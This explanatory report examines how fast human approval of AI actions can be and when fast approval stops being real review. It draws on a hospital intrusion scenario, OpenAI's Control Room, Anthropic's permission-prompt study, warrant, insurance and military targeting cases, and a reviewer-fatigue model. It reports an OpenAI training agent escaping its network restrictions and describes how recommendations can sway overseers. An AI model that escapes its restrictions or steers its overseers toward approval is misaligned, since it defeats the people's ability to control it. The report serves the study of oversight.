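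Researchers disagree about how much the memos influence the votes, partly because they have studied different groups of petitions. Across all petitions, David Stras found that the Court's decision differed from the pool's recommendation in 1.46 per cent of cases in the 1984 and 1985 terms and 0.86 per cent in 1991 and 1992, according to ABA Journal's *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says*. Most petitions are hopeless, so these low rates don't show that the justices rubber-stamp the recommendations. The Court now accepts about 1 per cent of petitions, so a clerk who recommended refusing every one without reading it would agree with the Court in about 99 per cent of cases.

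Palmer (2001), in *The "Bermuda Triangle?"*, studied only cases that the Court agreed to hear, and her results suggest the opposite. In the 1984 and 1985 terms, the memos recommended hearing 151 of 296 such cases and refusing 71. For nearly all the others, they suggested another step, such as asking for the government's views. She concludes that the justices make their own judgments and use the memos mainly as summaries.

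Palmer also checked whether the shared memo made the justices vote more alike. Before the pool began, at least four of the five justices who later formed it voted together in 74 per cent of the cases the Court accepted, compared with 71 per cent afterwards. The share of cases in which all five voted together rose from 32 to 41 per cent, but this agreement had declined by the 1980s, when the pool had six members.

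Her evidence shows that justices often overrule a memo once a case has their attention. It can't show how many good cases never got that far, because Justice Lewis Powell, whose papers she used, had destroyed his records of refused petitions. Her data would therefore miss a kind of mistake that a shared brief can cause, in which a memo wrongly dismisses a petition and every justice in the pool follows it.

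Petitions that reached the discussion list are a better test, since more of them could have gone either way. *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks* (Black, Boyd and Bryan, 2014) examined such petitions from 1986 to 1993. Justices followed the memo's recommendation in 75 per cent of about 9,500 votes, according to *Academic highlight* (Frost, 2015). They followed it more often when it fitted the other information in the memo. They also took account of who had written the memo, and were more likely to accept advice to hear a case if the clerk worked for a justice with politics similar to their own.

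The best evidence that memos change outcomes comes from *Seasonal Affective Disorder* (2015), which matched similar petitions from different times of year. New clerks, who start in July with a few days of training, were 36 per cent less likely to recommend hearing a case in their early memos than in later ones. Petitions that arrived over the summer were 16 per cent less likely to succeed. A petition's merits don't depend on when it arrives, so the clerks' caution probably denied some people a hearing. Part of the effect may instead come from the justices considering the summer's petitions, more than 1,800 in recent years, at a single conference.

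The influence also seems to be greatest in close cases. *Seasonal Affective Disorder* cites a 2012 study by Ryan Black and Christina Boyd, which found that the clerk's politics affected whether a justice followed advice to hear a case when the petition was of middling quality, but made no detectable difference when it was clearly strong or clearly weak. An overseer at an approval gate likewise depends most on the brief when the evidence is evenly balanced.

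Alito and Gorsuch can't accept a case alone, because that takes four votes, but either can make the others discuss a petition that the pool memo dismissed. A hospital that puts one independent reader among five overseers would need a similar rule. If four overseers share a misleading brief and the fifth reads the logs, the fifth will always be outvoted. The independent reading would have some effect if that person could pause the action and show the others the missing evidence. However, the hospital would then have to wait for that particular person's answer, which takes 90 seconds on average and longer if they are checking logs.

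## How short the wait can become

Shared queues, short briefs and parallel review can't remove all of the wait, because a person still has to see the request, read it and answer. A latency floor is the shortest approval latency left once every removable delay is gone, and human approval has two such floors. The response floor is the time a person needs to give any answer. The judgement floor is the longer time a person needs to examine a case well enough that they would probably refuse a bad request. If a hospital gives its overseers less time than the judgement floor, it still gets a yes or a no to every request, but the answers depend less and less on the case as that time shrinks.

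### The time to respond at all

Psychologists have timed simple responses since the nineteenth century. A person who is waiting for a light and has one button to press needs about a quarter of a second. Choosing between buttons takes longer, and in the early 1950s the psychologists William Edmund Hick and Ray Hyman worked out by how much. One common form of Hick's law gives the response time for $n$ equally likely options as

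$$T = t_0 + b \log_2 n,$$

where $t_0$ is the time with a single option and $b$ is the time that each doubling of the options adds, typically about 0.15 seconds. Choosing between "approve" and "refuse" therefore takes about 0.4 seconds, and choosing among eight buttons about 0.7.

The law covers practised responses in which each signal has its own button, so it doesn't apply to comparing eight plans for a hospital network. If each plan takes 15 words to describe, reading all eight takes 30 seconds at Brysbaert's average speed, a hundred times the 0.3 seconds that the six extra buttons add.

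Even with a short brief, reading is the largest part of the minimum response time. The times below, apart from reading, are rough assumptions about an overseer at a staffed desk.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 5 seconds |
| Opening the request | 3 seconds |
| Reading a 40-word brief | 10 seconds |
| Choosing and pressing a button | 2 seconds |
| Total | 20 seconds |

A slow reader needs about four seconds more. The parallel-review calculation allowed 20 seconds for everything after noticing, which is enough for slow readers too. On that more cautious assumption, the minimum response time is 25 seconds.

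The hospital could cut the total wait further, to about 10 seconds, by using a ten-word request that opens automatically. An overseer who watches for a single alarm with an agreed meaning could respond in under a second, but someone who responds to an alarm light knows only that the AI is requesting approval.

### The time to judge a case

A person can press "approve" long before they know whether they should. Researchers often describe how people decide with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds, here "approve" and "refuse". The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and it is higher for clear cases. Because the evidence is noisy, the total can reach the wrong threshold first, even when the drift favours the right one (*Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*).

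People seem to lower their thresholds when they need to answer quickly. In *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks*, participants judged moving dots after being told to be either fast or accurate. The dots moved together strongly in some trials and weakly in others. The researchers let the drift rate vary with how strongly the dots moved together and the threshold vary with the instructions, and the model accurately predicted the spread of response times in all four conditions.

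Suppose that each threshold is a distance $a$ from the starting point, the drift rate towards the correct answer is $v$, and $s$ measures the noise. The probability of a correct answer and the average thinking time are then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\,(2P - 1).$$

The hospital's overseers need 20 seconds to open, read and answer a request, and they think for another 70 seconds on average. They judge 90 per cent of requests correctly. $a/v$ is therefore 87.5 seconds, since 87.5 × 0.8 = 70. Moving the thresholds changes both speed and accuracy.

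| Thresholds | Thinking time | Whole review | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 seconds | 20 seconds | 50% |
| A quarter of the present distance | 6 seconds | 26 seconds | 63% |
| Half | 22 seconds | 42 seconds | 75% |
| Present distance | 70 seconds | 90 seconds | 90% |
| Double | 171 seconds | 191 seconds | 99% |

Halving the thresholds cuts the review from 90 seconds to 42, but mistakes rise from one request in ten to one in four. With the thresholds at zero, the overseer's decisions are no better than a coin toss, although a real overseer who stopped examining requests would more likely approve them all.

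The judgement floor therefore depends on how many mistakes the hospital will accept. Overseers need 90 seconds per review to refuse nine in ten harmful requests, but only 42 seconds to refuse three in four.

These figures are analogies more than predictions. According to *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information*, researchers typically apply the model to very fast choices between two options, though one application covered a task lasting several seconds. A 90-second review is well outside that range. The shape of the trade-off is more reliable than the numbers, but it may be a best case. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* describes the model as a special case of a statistically optimal test, which needs the least evidence on average for a given accuracy. An overseer who uses the same evidence less efficiently would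 take longer or make more mistakes.

A clearer brief can speed up a decision without lowering the thresholds. It can raise the drift rate, because the overseer learns more from each second of reading. If it doubled the rate and the thresholds stayed where they were, thinking time would fall from 70 seconds to 43 and accuracy would rise to 99 per cent. Good briefs are worth so much effort because they improve both speed and accuracy.

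A recommendation can save time in a more dangerous way, by moving the overseer's starting point toward approval. Suppose "I recommend approval" puts the overseer halfway to the "approve" threshold before any evidence comes in. Sound requests then take 39 seconds of thought instead of 70, and overseers approve almost all of them. But overseers catch only 67.5 per cent of harmful requests, down from 90 per cent. The average latency still drops because most requests are sound.

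Some facts also take time to get, however fast the overseer works. In the hospital's case, the logins to servers A and B might be maintenance, but the contractor who could confirm it isn't answering the phone. Until someone reaches the contractor, thinking longer about the same brief helps little. If the decision depends on the answer, the judgement floor is the time it takes to reach the contractor, and the overseer may have to decide sooner than that.

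### The hospital's wait after every change

The hospital can combine the changes from earlier sections. It starts with ten overseers who each have their own queue, then moves them to a shared queue, shortens the briefs, seats them at a desk where they notice an alarm within five seconds, and finally sends each request to five of them and acts on the first answer.

| Arrangement | Noticing | Queueing | Review | Total latency |
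|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | 2 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 32 minutes |
| One pool of ten | 2 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 6 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| Shorter briefs | 2 minutes | almost none | 90 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| Always-staffed desk | 5 seconds | almost none | 90 seconds | 95 seconds |
| First of five answers | 5 seconds | none if a team is free | 34 seconds | 39 seconds |

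With two teams of five and 80 requests an hour, waiting for a free team adds about three seconds to the last figure.

The time each change saves depends on the order in which the changes are made. Pooling saves 23 minutes here only because it comes first. If the hospital had shortened its briefs but kept separate queues, each overseer would be busy 20 per cent of the time, and requests would queue for about 22 seconds. Total latency would be 3.9 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes in a pool. Pooling and short briefs mostly remove the same queueing time, so a hospital with good briefs could keep overseers who know their own sites and lose little time.

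The last change is the hardest to justify. It saves 56 seconds, but keeping five people at the desk at all hours takes 21 full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness, compared with 4.2 for a single seat. It may also take the hospital below the judgement floor if the fastest overseer is the one with the lowest thresholds.

Approval in 95 seconds is well within the average breakout time of 29 minutes, even if detection takes five minutes first. But neither that nor the 39-second version is fast enough for the 27-second breakout. Even with unlimited approvers, the first answer would take 25 seconds, the response floor, which leaves two seconds to detect the intrusion, write the brief and act. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 took about six seconds just to assess one alert. Against the fastest intruders, a hospital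 has to rely on actions it authorised beforehand.

### Delay after the decision

An approved action may also take time to work once it has begun. OpenAI's *Control Room* is a central system that tracks the jobs its models run in research and can stop them. OpenAI reports that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains where the 35 seconds come from. Control Room receives the job's identification number and marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. That software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions, so it may keep accepting requests until the copy expires. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses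 all these requests until service returns.

An incident two months earlier shows how much longer a stop can take when an automatic shutdown fails. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, and faster acknowledgement could have shortened that delay by at most three minutes.

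If disconnecting a server took the hospital 35 seconds, the intruder would have 74 seconds after the AI's request, even if the first of five approvers to respond made the decision. Cutting the disconnection time to 5 seconds would save 30 seconds, more than half of what the four extra approvers save, without giving anyone less time to think. The AI can log in to the network equipment and load the commands while the overseer reads, so that only approval is needed to run them. Software outside the AI should control whether the commands run, because otherwise the AI could run them without approval.

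### Twelve approvals in a row

A response to an intrusion may need many approvals. If the hospital's AI has to ask before each of twelve steps, and each step depends on the one before, the 95-second waits add up to 19 minutes. An AI attacker working at the rate Meyers estimated would issue about 475 commands in that time. If detection takes five minutes, the hospital's AI would have to carry out all twelve steps in less than five minutes to finish within the average breakout time.

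Long sequences of approvals are also more likely to be delayed or stopped. One review in ten takes more than three minutes, so there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one of the twelve does. If each overseer wrongly refuses one sound request in ten, and the mistakes are independent, all twelve sound requests are approved only 28 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who approved the first step has reason to approve the next, but adding approvals still makes it more likely that a good plan stops partway. A half-finished plan can be worse than none, for example if the AI has changed the passwords and can't give the new ones to the night staff.

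Preparing every option in advance can save the hospital some of this time, but only if the descriptions are short. Suppose overseers want something other than the recommended action three times in ten. If the request contains only the recommended action, the AI has to prepare another option and ask again in those cases, which raises the average wait from 95 seconds to about 124. Listing three alternatives in the first request avoids the second round, but describing each in 40 words adds 30 seconds of reading, so the average wait is still about 125 seconds.

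The wait gets shorter when overseers already know the options. If the hospital has written and tested four standard responses and practised them with its staff, the brief can name the alternatives in about 15 words. Reading those takes four seconds, and the average wait is 99 seconds. Preparation lets people do part of the thinking when they aren't in a hurry. But in an attack that the planners didn't foresee, a familiar list could lead overseers to pick the closest option instead of asking for a better one.

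Bundling all twelve steps into one approval saves much more time. At the staffed desk, approving the whole plan from a 480-word brief takes just over three minutes instead of 19, but one mistaken approval then releases every step.

The hospital could also use two gates instead of one or twelve. The AI could first ask to disconnect server C, the one it is surest about, and get an answer in 95 seconds. The overseer could then read the plan for the other eleven steps with C already off the network. The second approval would come about four minutes and 40 seconds after the first request, but disconnecting C, the most urgent step, would have started three minutes earlier.

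### Human and automatic containment in a simulation

Canale also simulated letting software act without waiting for human approval. The simulation covers two days in an invented company with 200 staff, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, and contains 73 scored attacks. Under one policy, a human reviewed every alert. Under the other, an AI immediately isolated the affected account or machine if it was at least 80 per cent confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged harmless, and sent the rest to a human.

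| | Human reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | none | 16, including 2 against harmless activity |

The detection system raised alerts for only 39 of the 73 attacks, so neither policy could contain the other 34. Human review contained 32 of the 39, and the automatic policy contained 17. The automatic policy missed attacks because the AI closed some of their alerts as harmless, a failure that Tsegai and colleagues also found. Its faster median is therefore based on fewer attacks, possibly the more obvious ones, and doesn't show that it would have contained the same attacks 20 minutes sooner.

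The 28.7 minutes also depend heavily on an assumed review delay. No people took part, and the simulator drew each delay from what Canale calls "a working-hours distribution". In the same simulated company, the detection system typically took about four minutes to raise an alert, so most of the 28.7 minutes must come from the assumed delay.

At a hospital with a staffed desk, four minutes for detection and 95 seconds for approval would add up to a little under six minutes, less than the automatic policy's 8.9. This sum is rough because medians don't add exactly, but it suggests that the gap between human and automatic response times in the simulation is mainly due to staffing. At 90 seconds each, the 76 daily reviews would take less than two hours in total. The simulation can't show whether people who decide in 90 seconds would contain as many attacks as its simulated reviewers did.

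The automatic policy took 14 correct actions and two wrongful ones a day, but that ratio depends on the simulated company's high rate of attack, about 49 a day. With one attack a day and the same harmless activity, the policy would take a correct action about once every three or four days and still take two wrongful ones daily. Requiring 95 per cent confidence reduced the wrongful actions only to 1.3 a day. In a hospital, each wrongful action could cut a ward off from its lab results. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which the AI is very confident and a mistake would do little damage.

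### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Planners have probably worked harder to save time on the American nuclear launch order than on any other human approval. Only the president can order a launch, and a missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites detect its heat within about a minute. Officers then have a few minutes to assess the warning and get the president on a call. Once the president decides, sending the order and launching missiles from their silos takes roughly five minutes. Estimates of the time left for the decision usually range from about six to twelve minutes, and a submarine firing from nearby waters would leave less. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide.

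The arrangements remove almost every other delay. A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase containing the war plans, which staff have reduced to a short menu of options. The president carries a card with codes that prove who is giving the order. Crews sit by the missiles day and night, and the order is about as long as a text message. The hospital equivalent is a staffed desk with prepared options and commands that are ready to run.

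The menu helps a president choose a response, but judging whether the attack is real is harder. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise reached live warning screens and showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off before officers established that no satellite or radar had detected a missile. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip generated false counts of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, recounted that during one false alarm of this period, a caller woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when he got another call cancelling the alarm.

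In 1979, officers exposed the mistake by checking the screens against data directly from the sensors. A faster menu or a shorter order would have helped only by leaving more time for that check. Some confirmation also can't come early, because ground-based radars can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon, several minutes after satellites have detected the launch. The minimum time the president needs for judgement therefore depends partly on the physics of missile flight.

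Critics of these arrangements want to remove the deadline. American submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos, so a president could wait to see whether the warheads landed and still be able to respond. On this view, the president has to rush only to save the missiles in the silos, and the country could retire those missiles or take them off alert. Supporters reply that an enemy who expects a quick launch can't plan on destroying the missiles first.

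A hospital can gain time in a similar way, with far less at stake. If its network separates the pharmacy and laboratory from the server that stores old scans, an intruder on that server needs longer to reach them. The overseer could then disconnect only server C and keep phoning the contractor before deciding about A and B.

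## When fast approval stops being review

The hospital's fastest arrangements rely on overseers who need about 90 seconds per request. Some overseers may spend that time examining the case, while others may glance at the screen, finish an email and press "approve". Those who only glance never take in the evidence, so even a complete and honest brief can't help them. This failure of attention differs from being swayed, where an overseer considers the case but follows the AI's advice against the evidence, as some analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial seem to have done.

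### Approval rate and catch rate

An overseer who approves 99 per cent of requests is not necessarily rubber-stamping them, since that can be the right rate if 1 per cent of requests are dangerous. The table compares four reviewers who each receive 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99% | 100% | 0 |
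| Catches 13.6% of dangers, refuses nothing safe | 99.86% | 13.6% | 86 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Refuses one request in a hundred at random | 99% | 1% | 99 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate. If $d$ is the share of requests that are dangerous, $h$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of safe requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses, the approval rate is

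$$A = 1 - d\,h - (1-d)\,f.$$

When $d$ is 1 per cent, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100 per cent lowers $A$ by only one percentage point. A slight change in how often the reviewer refuses safe requests can completely hide that drop.

Real dangers aren't a good way to measure the catch rate either, because they are rare and people may never discover the ones they missed. A hospital can instead plant harmless requests that it knows overseers should refuse, make sure approving them does nothing, and count the refusals. It needs a fair number of them, because if overseers refuse 18 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent, while 90 refusals out of 100 narrow the range to between 82 and 95. In a pool that handles 80 requests an hour, planting one for every hundred real ones would produce 100 results in 125 hours. The hospital would also have to track wrongful refusals,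 since an overseer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

### Anthropic's permission study

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest planted test of approval prompts, a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it ran nothing harmful.

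Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, an AI that checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

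The right-hand column matters most to anyone who wants a human to back up an automatic check. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier had let through, about 5 per cent. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the user would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but users would have had to answer every prompt.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit probably contributed to the drop, but part of it may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

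The 13.6 per cent figure may be too low for ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer on a real project. Anthropic also makes the classifier and published the comparison to explain why it was turning auto mode on by default. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier for both the classifier and the testers to catch. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned there that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

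Even with these limits, the study is strong evidence that showing people a prompt doesn't guarantee that they read it. No brief misled the testers, and the danger was visible in the text of the command.

Data from real use is harder to interpret. Claude Code's users rejected 3 per cent of single permission prompts but 39 per cent of plans. This suggests that the same people look harder at a whole plan than at one command, which supports the hospital's idea of grouping steps. It doesn't show that they catch more dangers in plans, because a developer may reject a safe plan for being clumsy or for solving the wrong problem. The approval rate for prompts was 93 per cent in the earlier post and 97 per cent in August. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests, and the approval rate doesn't show which.

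### Search warrants in Utah

Judges who review search warrants do a job much like an overseer's. In Utah, a police officer submits a sworn affidavit through an electronic system. The judge on call gets an alert, opens the file, and approves or denies the search. The officer wants approval, and the person whose home or phone would be searched usually doesn't know about the request.

The system records to the second when the judge opens the file and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study more than 33,000 applications from 2017 to 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds. Judges approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds of opening it. They approved 93 per cent of applications on first submission and 98 per cent eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew.

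Like any approval rates, these can't show on their own how carefully judges reviewed the applications, since officers may seldom submit a bad one. De Figueiredo and colleagues also compared review times with the length of the affidavits. The median affidavit had 979 words, which takes about four minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed. Many judges approved too quickly to have read the whole affidavit even at 650 words a minute, which is closer to scanning than reading. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was no higher when the researchers counted only the words that set out the facts of the case.

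That correlation probably understates how much judges read. Some files stayed open for hours, perhaps because the judge was doing something else, and a few such cases can hide a link that holds for the rest. The study's medians for different types of crime show a clear pattern.

| Type of crime | Median affidavit length | Median time to approve | Implied reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 words | 1 min 58 s | 335 words a minute |
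| Property | 1,149 words | 3 min 22 s | 341 words a minute |
| Violent | 1,190 words | 3 min 17 s | 362 words a minute |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 words | 3 min 49 s | 371 words a minute |

The speeds are rough, because the affidavit of median length isn't necessarily the one with the median review time. But judges did spend more time on longer types of file, and an experienced judge who skips the standard paragraphs could read at that pace. Judges also spent a median of nearly seven minutes on applications they denied, more than twice as long as on approvals. They may have slowed down when something looked wrong, although they also have to give a reason for a denial.

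The approvals within a minute are much harder to defend. There were 1,863 of them, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median review took 43 seconds, although the affidavits were about as long as the others, with a median of 1,008 words. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "[a] rose gold iPhone" that named no owner and so, read literally, covered anyone's. About half of the affidavits approved within a minute closely resembled another one in the data, which might excuse some of the speed, but the same was true of the slower approvals.

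Nobody knows how many applications the judges should have denied. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with very weak grounds, but they hadn't planted any flawed applications as tests and had no copies of the denied ones. The study is therefore a good measure of review speed but a very poor one of how often judges caught bad applications. Not all the judges were rubber-stamping, since some denied more than a fifth of applications while colleagues in the same district approved nearly everything.

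Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026), it says it pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers didn't make the corrections it suggested. The judiciary's own data give an average of about 12 minutes per warrant, which is consistent with a three-minute median because a few very long reviews can raise an average a great deal. In the study, the mean fell from nearly 23 minutes to nine when the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) found the same pattern in earlier state data, with an average of about eight minutes even though judges approved nearly 60 per cent of warrants in under three.

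Electronic files don't seem to be what made the reviews fast. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study, done when applications were on paper, in which researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings. The median length was two minutes and 12 seconds. But software has made applications easier to file, and the number submitted per day in Utah rose from about 27 in 2017 to 42 in early 2020.

A hospital can use the same comparison between approval time and the length of the brief. At 650 words a minute, a 240-word brief takes 22 seconds to read, so an overseer who approves it in ten seconds hasn't read it all. A slower approval doesn't prove that the overseer read the brief, since someone who takes three minutes may have been on the phone.

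### Cigna's batch denials

The best-documented case of approval without individual review comes from the health insurer Cigna, where doctors were approving denials of claims. Its software, PxDx, compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair didn't match the insurer's list, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

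That average came from internal company documents. The doctors signed claims in batches, so they didn't necessarily look at each one for 1.2 seconds. A doctor who spent one minute on a batch of 50 would have the same average. In 1.2 seconds, a person can read about five words. The claim that doctors never opened the patients' files rests on former employees' accounts, but it is hard to see how the doctors could have opened them at that speed.

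Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it covered routine, low-cost procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. Patients could still be left with the bill. Cigna defended the matching rule more than the doctors' review, and the rule may be a reasonable way to handle cheap tests. But then the software made the decision, and the doctor's signature only made it look as if someone had reviewed the claim. ProPublica noted that many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds.

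### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it used AI to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. *Testing the Limits*, an article by Shoker and Dorsey on AI and the law of war, repeats the 20-second figure and attributes it to some soldiers.

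The evidence for this review time is therefore testimony, without logs like Utah's or company documents like Cigna's. Several officers gave broadly consistent accounts, which makes them credible, but the accounts can't show how long a typical review took across the army or how many people on the list the army attacked.

Israel's military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it meets the legal requirements. The two accounts conflict over what the system did and how people used it, and the existence of a rule requiring independent examination isn't evidence that analysts followed it.

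If the officers' description is right, what they checked was a bigger problem than how long they spent checking. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name or uses a militant's old phone. An officer could do this check attentively every time and still have a catch rate near zero for such mistakes.

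### American targeting in Iran

The United States used Maven Smart System, an AI-supported system made by Palantir, in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines intelligence from many sources, proposes targets and suggests how to attack them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. The campaign's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said more than 1,000 were struck in the first 24 hours, according to *The Hour That Worked*, a RUSI commentary by Burak Oktenli.

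A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. A hundred teams working in parallel could each have spent almost two and a half hours per target, and planners may have reviewed many targets before the war began. Cooper also said that AI turns processes that took hours or days "into seconds". Oktenli takes this as evidence that human deliberation had almost vanished, but Cooper could equally have meant how quickly the software sorts data. No public record gives the review time per target, so the allegation that people approved strikes in seconds remains unproven.

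Much of the debate concerns a first-day strike that hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The site had once belonged to a military compound, and preliminary findings from the military's investigation indicate that the targeting data was about nine years out of date. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The sources said that Maven had recommended the site, that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm hadn't assessed the site before the strike. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

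American officials told the New York Times in March that the likely cause was "human error in wartime" and that new technology was probably not to blame. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released its findings, and EconoTimes wrote on 23 October that they were still unpublished. In Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Matthew Fecteau, an army officer giving his personal view, says analysts verify targets, lawyers review them and commanders decide. He adds that people validated the Minab strike using satellite images and intelligence reviews.

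If Fecteau is right, a human review took place but failed, possibly for a reason other than inattention. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little cause to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old satellite photographs with newer ones, which showed extra walls and a separate entrance. The technology news site The Decoder describes an analyst's note about the school that the military missed because its databases weren't connected. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the databases, didn't address that flaw directly and instead cited its analysts' thorough work.

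Ten minutes spent comparing photographs, or a required check on the age of the data, might have saved the school, but another ten minutes with the same file probably would not have. Oktenli's better argument is that no step in the process required anyone to ask whether the information was still true. He plausibly blames the pace for removing the chance to ask, but he also mentions the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which shows that stale or mistaken information can pass human review without any AI.

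### When more requests make review worse

Sending more requests to a human seems safer, but each one uses up some of that person's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what follows. An AI guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer starts out perfectly reliable and begins to tire after $C$ reviews. The chance of judging the next dangerous action correctly, after $\ell$ reviews, is

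$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

With a capacity $C$ of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The share caught falls to half by the 50th request and is one in five from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or if a tired reviewer approves it. Sending a larger share of actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 example actions.

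| Reviews before tiring | Best share to send | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through if the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the human let more dangers through than sending about two thirds. The same formula gives a rough estimate for the hospital. An overseer who handles 8 requests an hour gets 64 in an eight-hour shift. With a capacity of 25 and dangers spread evenly over the shift, the overseer would catch 76 per cent of them. If a filter settled half of the requests, the overseer would see 32 and catch 98 per cent of the dangers among them. The filter could then wrongly approve up to 23 per cent of all dangerous requests before the hospital became less safe than with no filter.

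This is a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan says plainly that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer never recovers, while a real one can take a break. About two thirds of the example actions were dangerous, far more than at most approval gates. The simulation also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Their catch rate then fell by about 70 per cent after 50 prompts, which lies between Turan's curves for capacities of 10 and 25. That makes the assumed decline believable, but it is one comparison with a study that had its own problems. The general warning seems sound, but the simulation's exact percentages shouldn't guide staffing.

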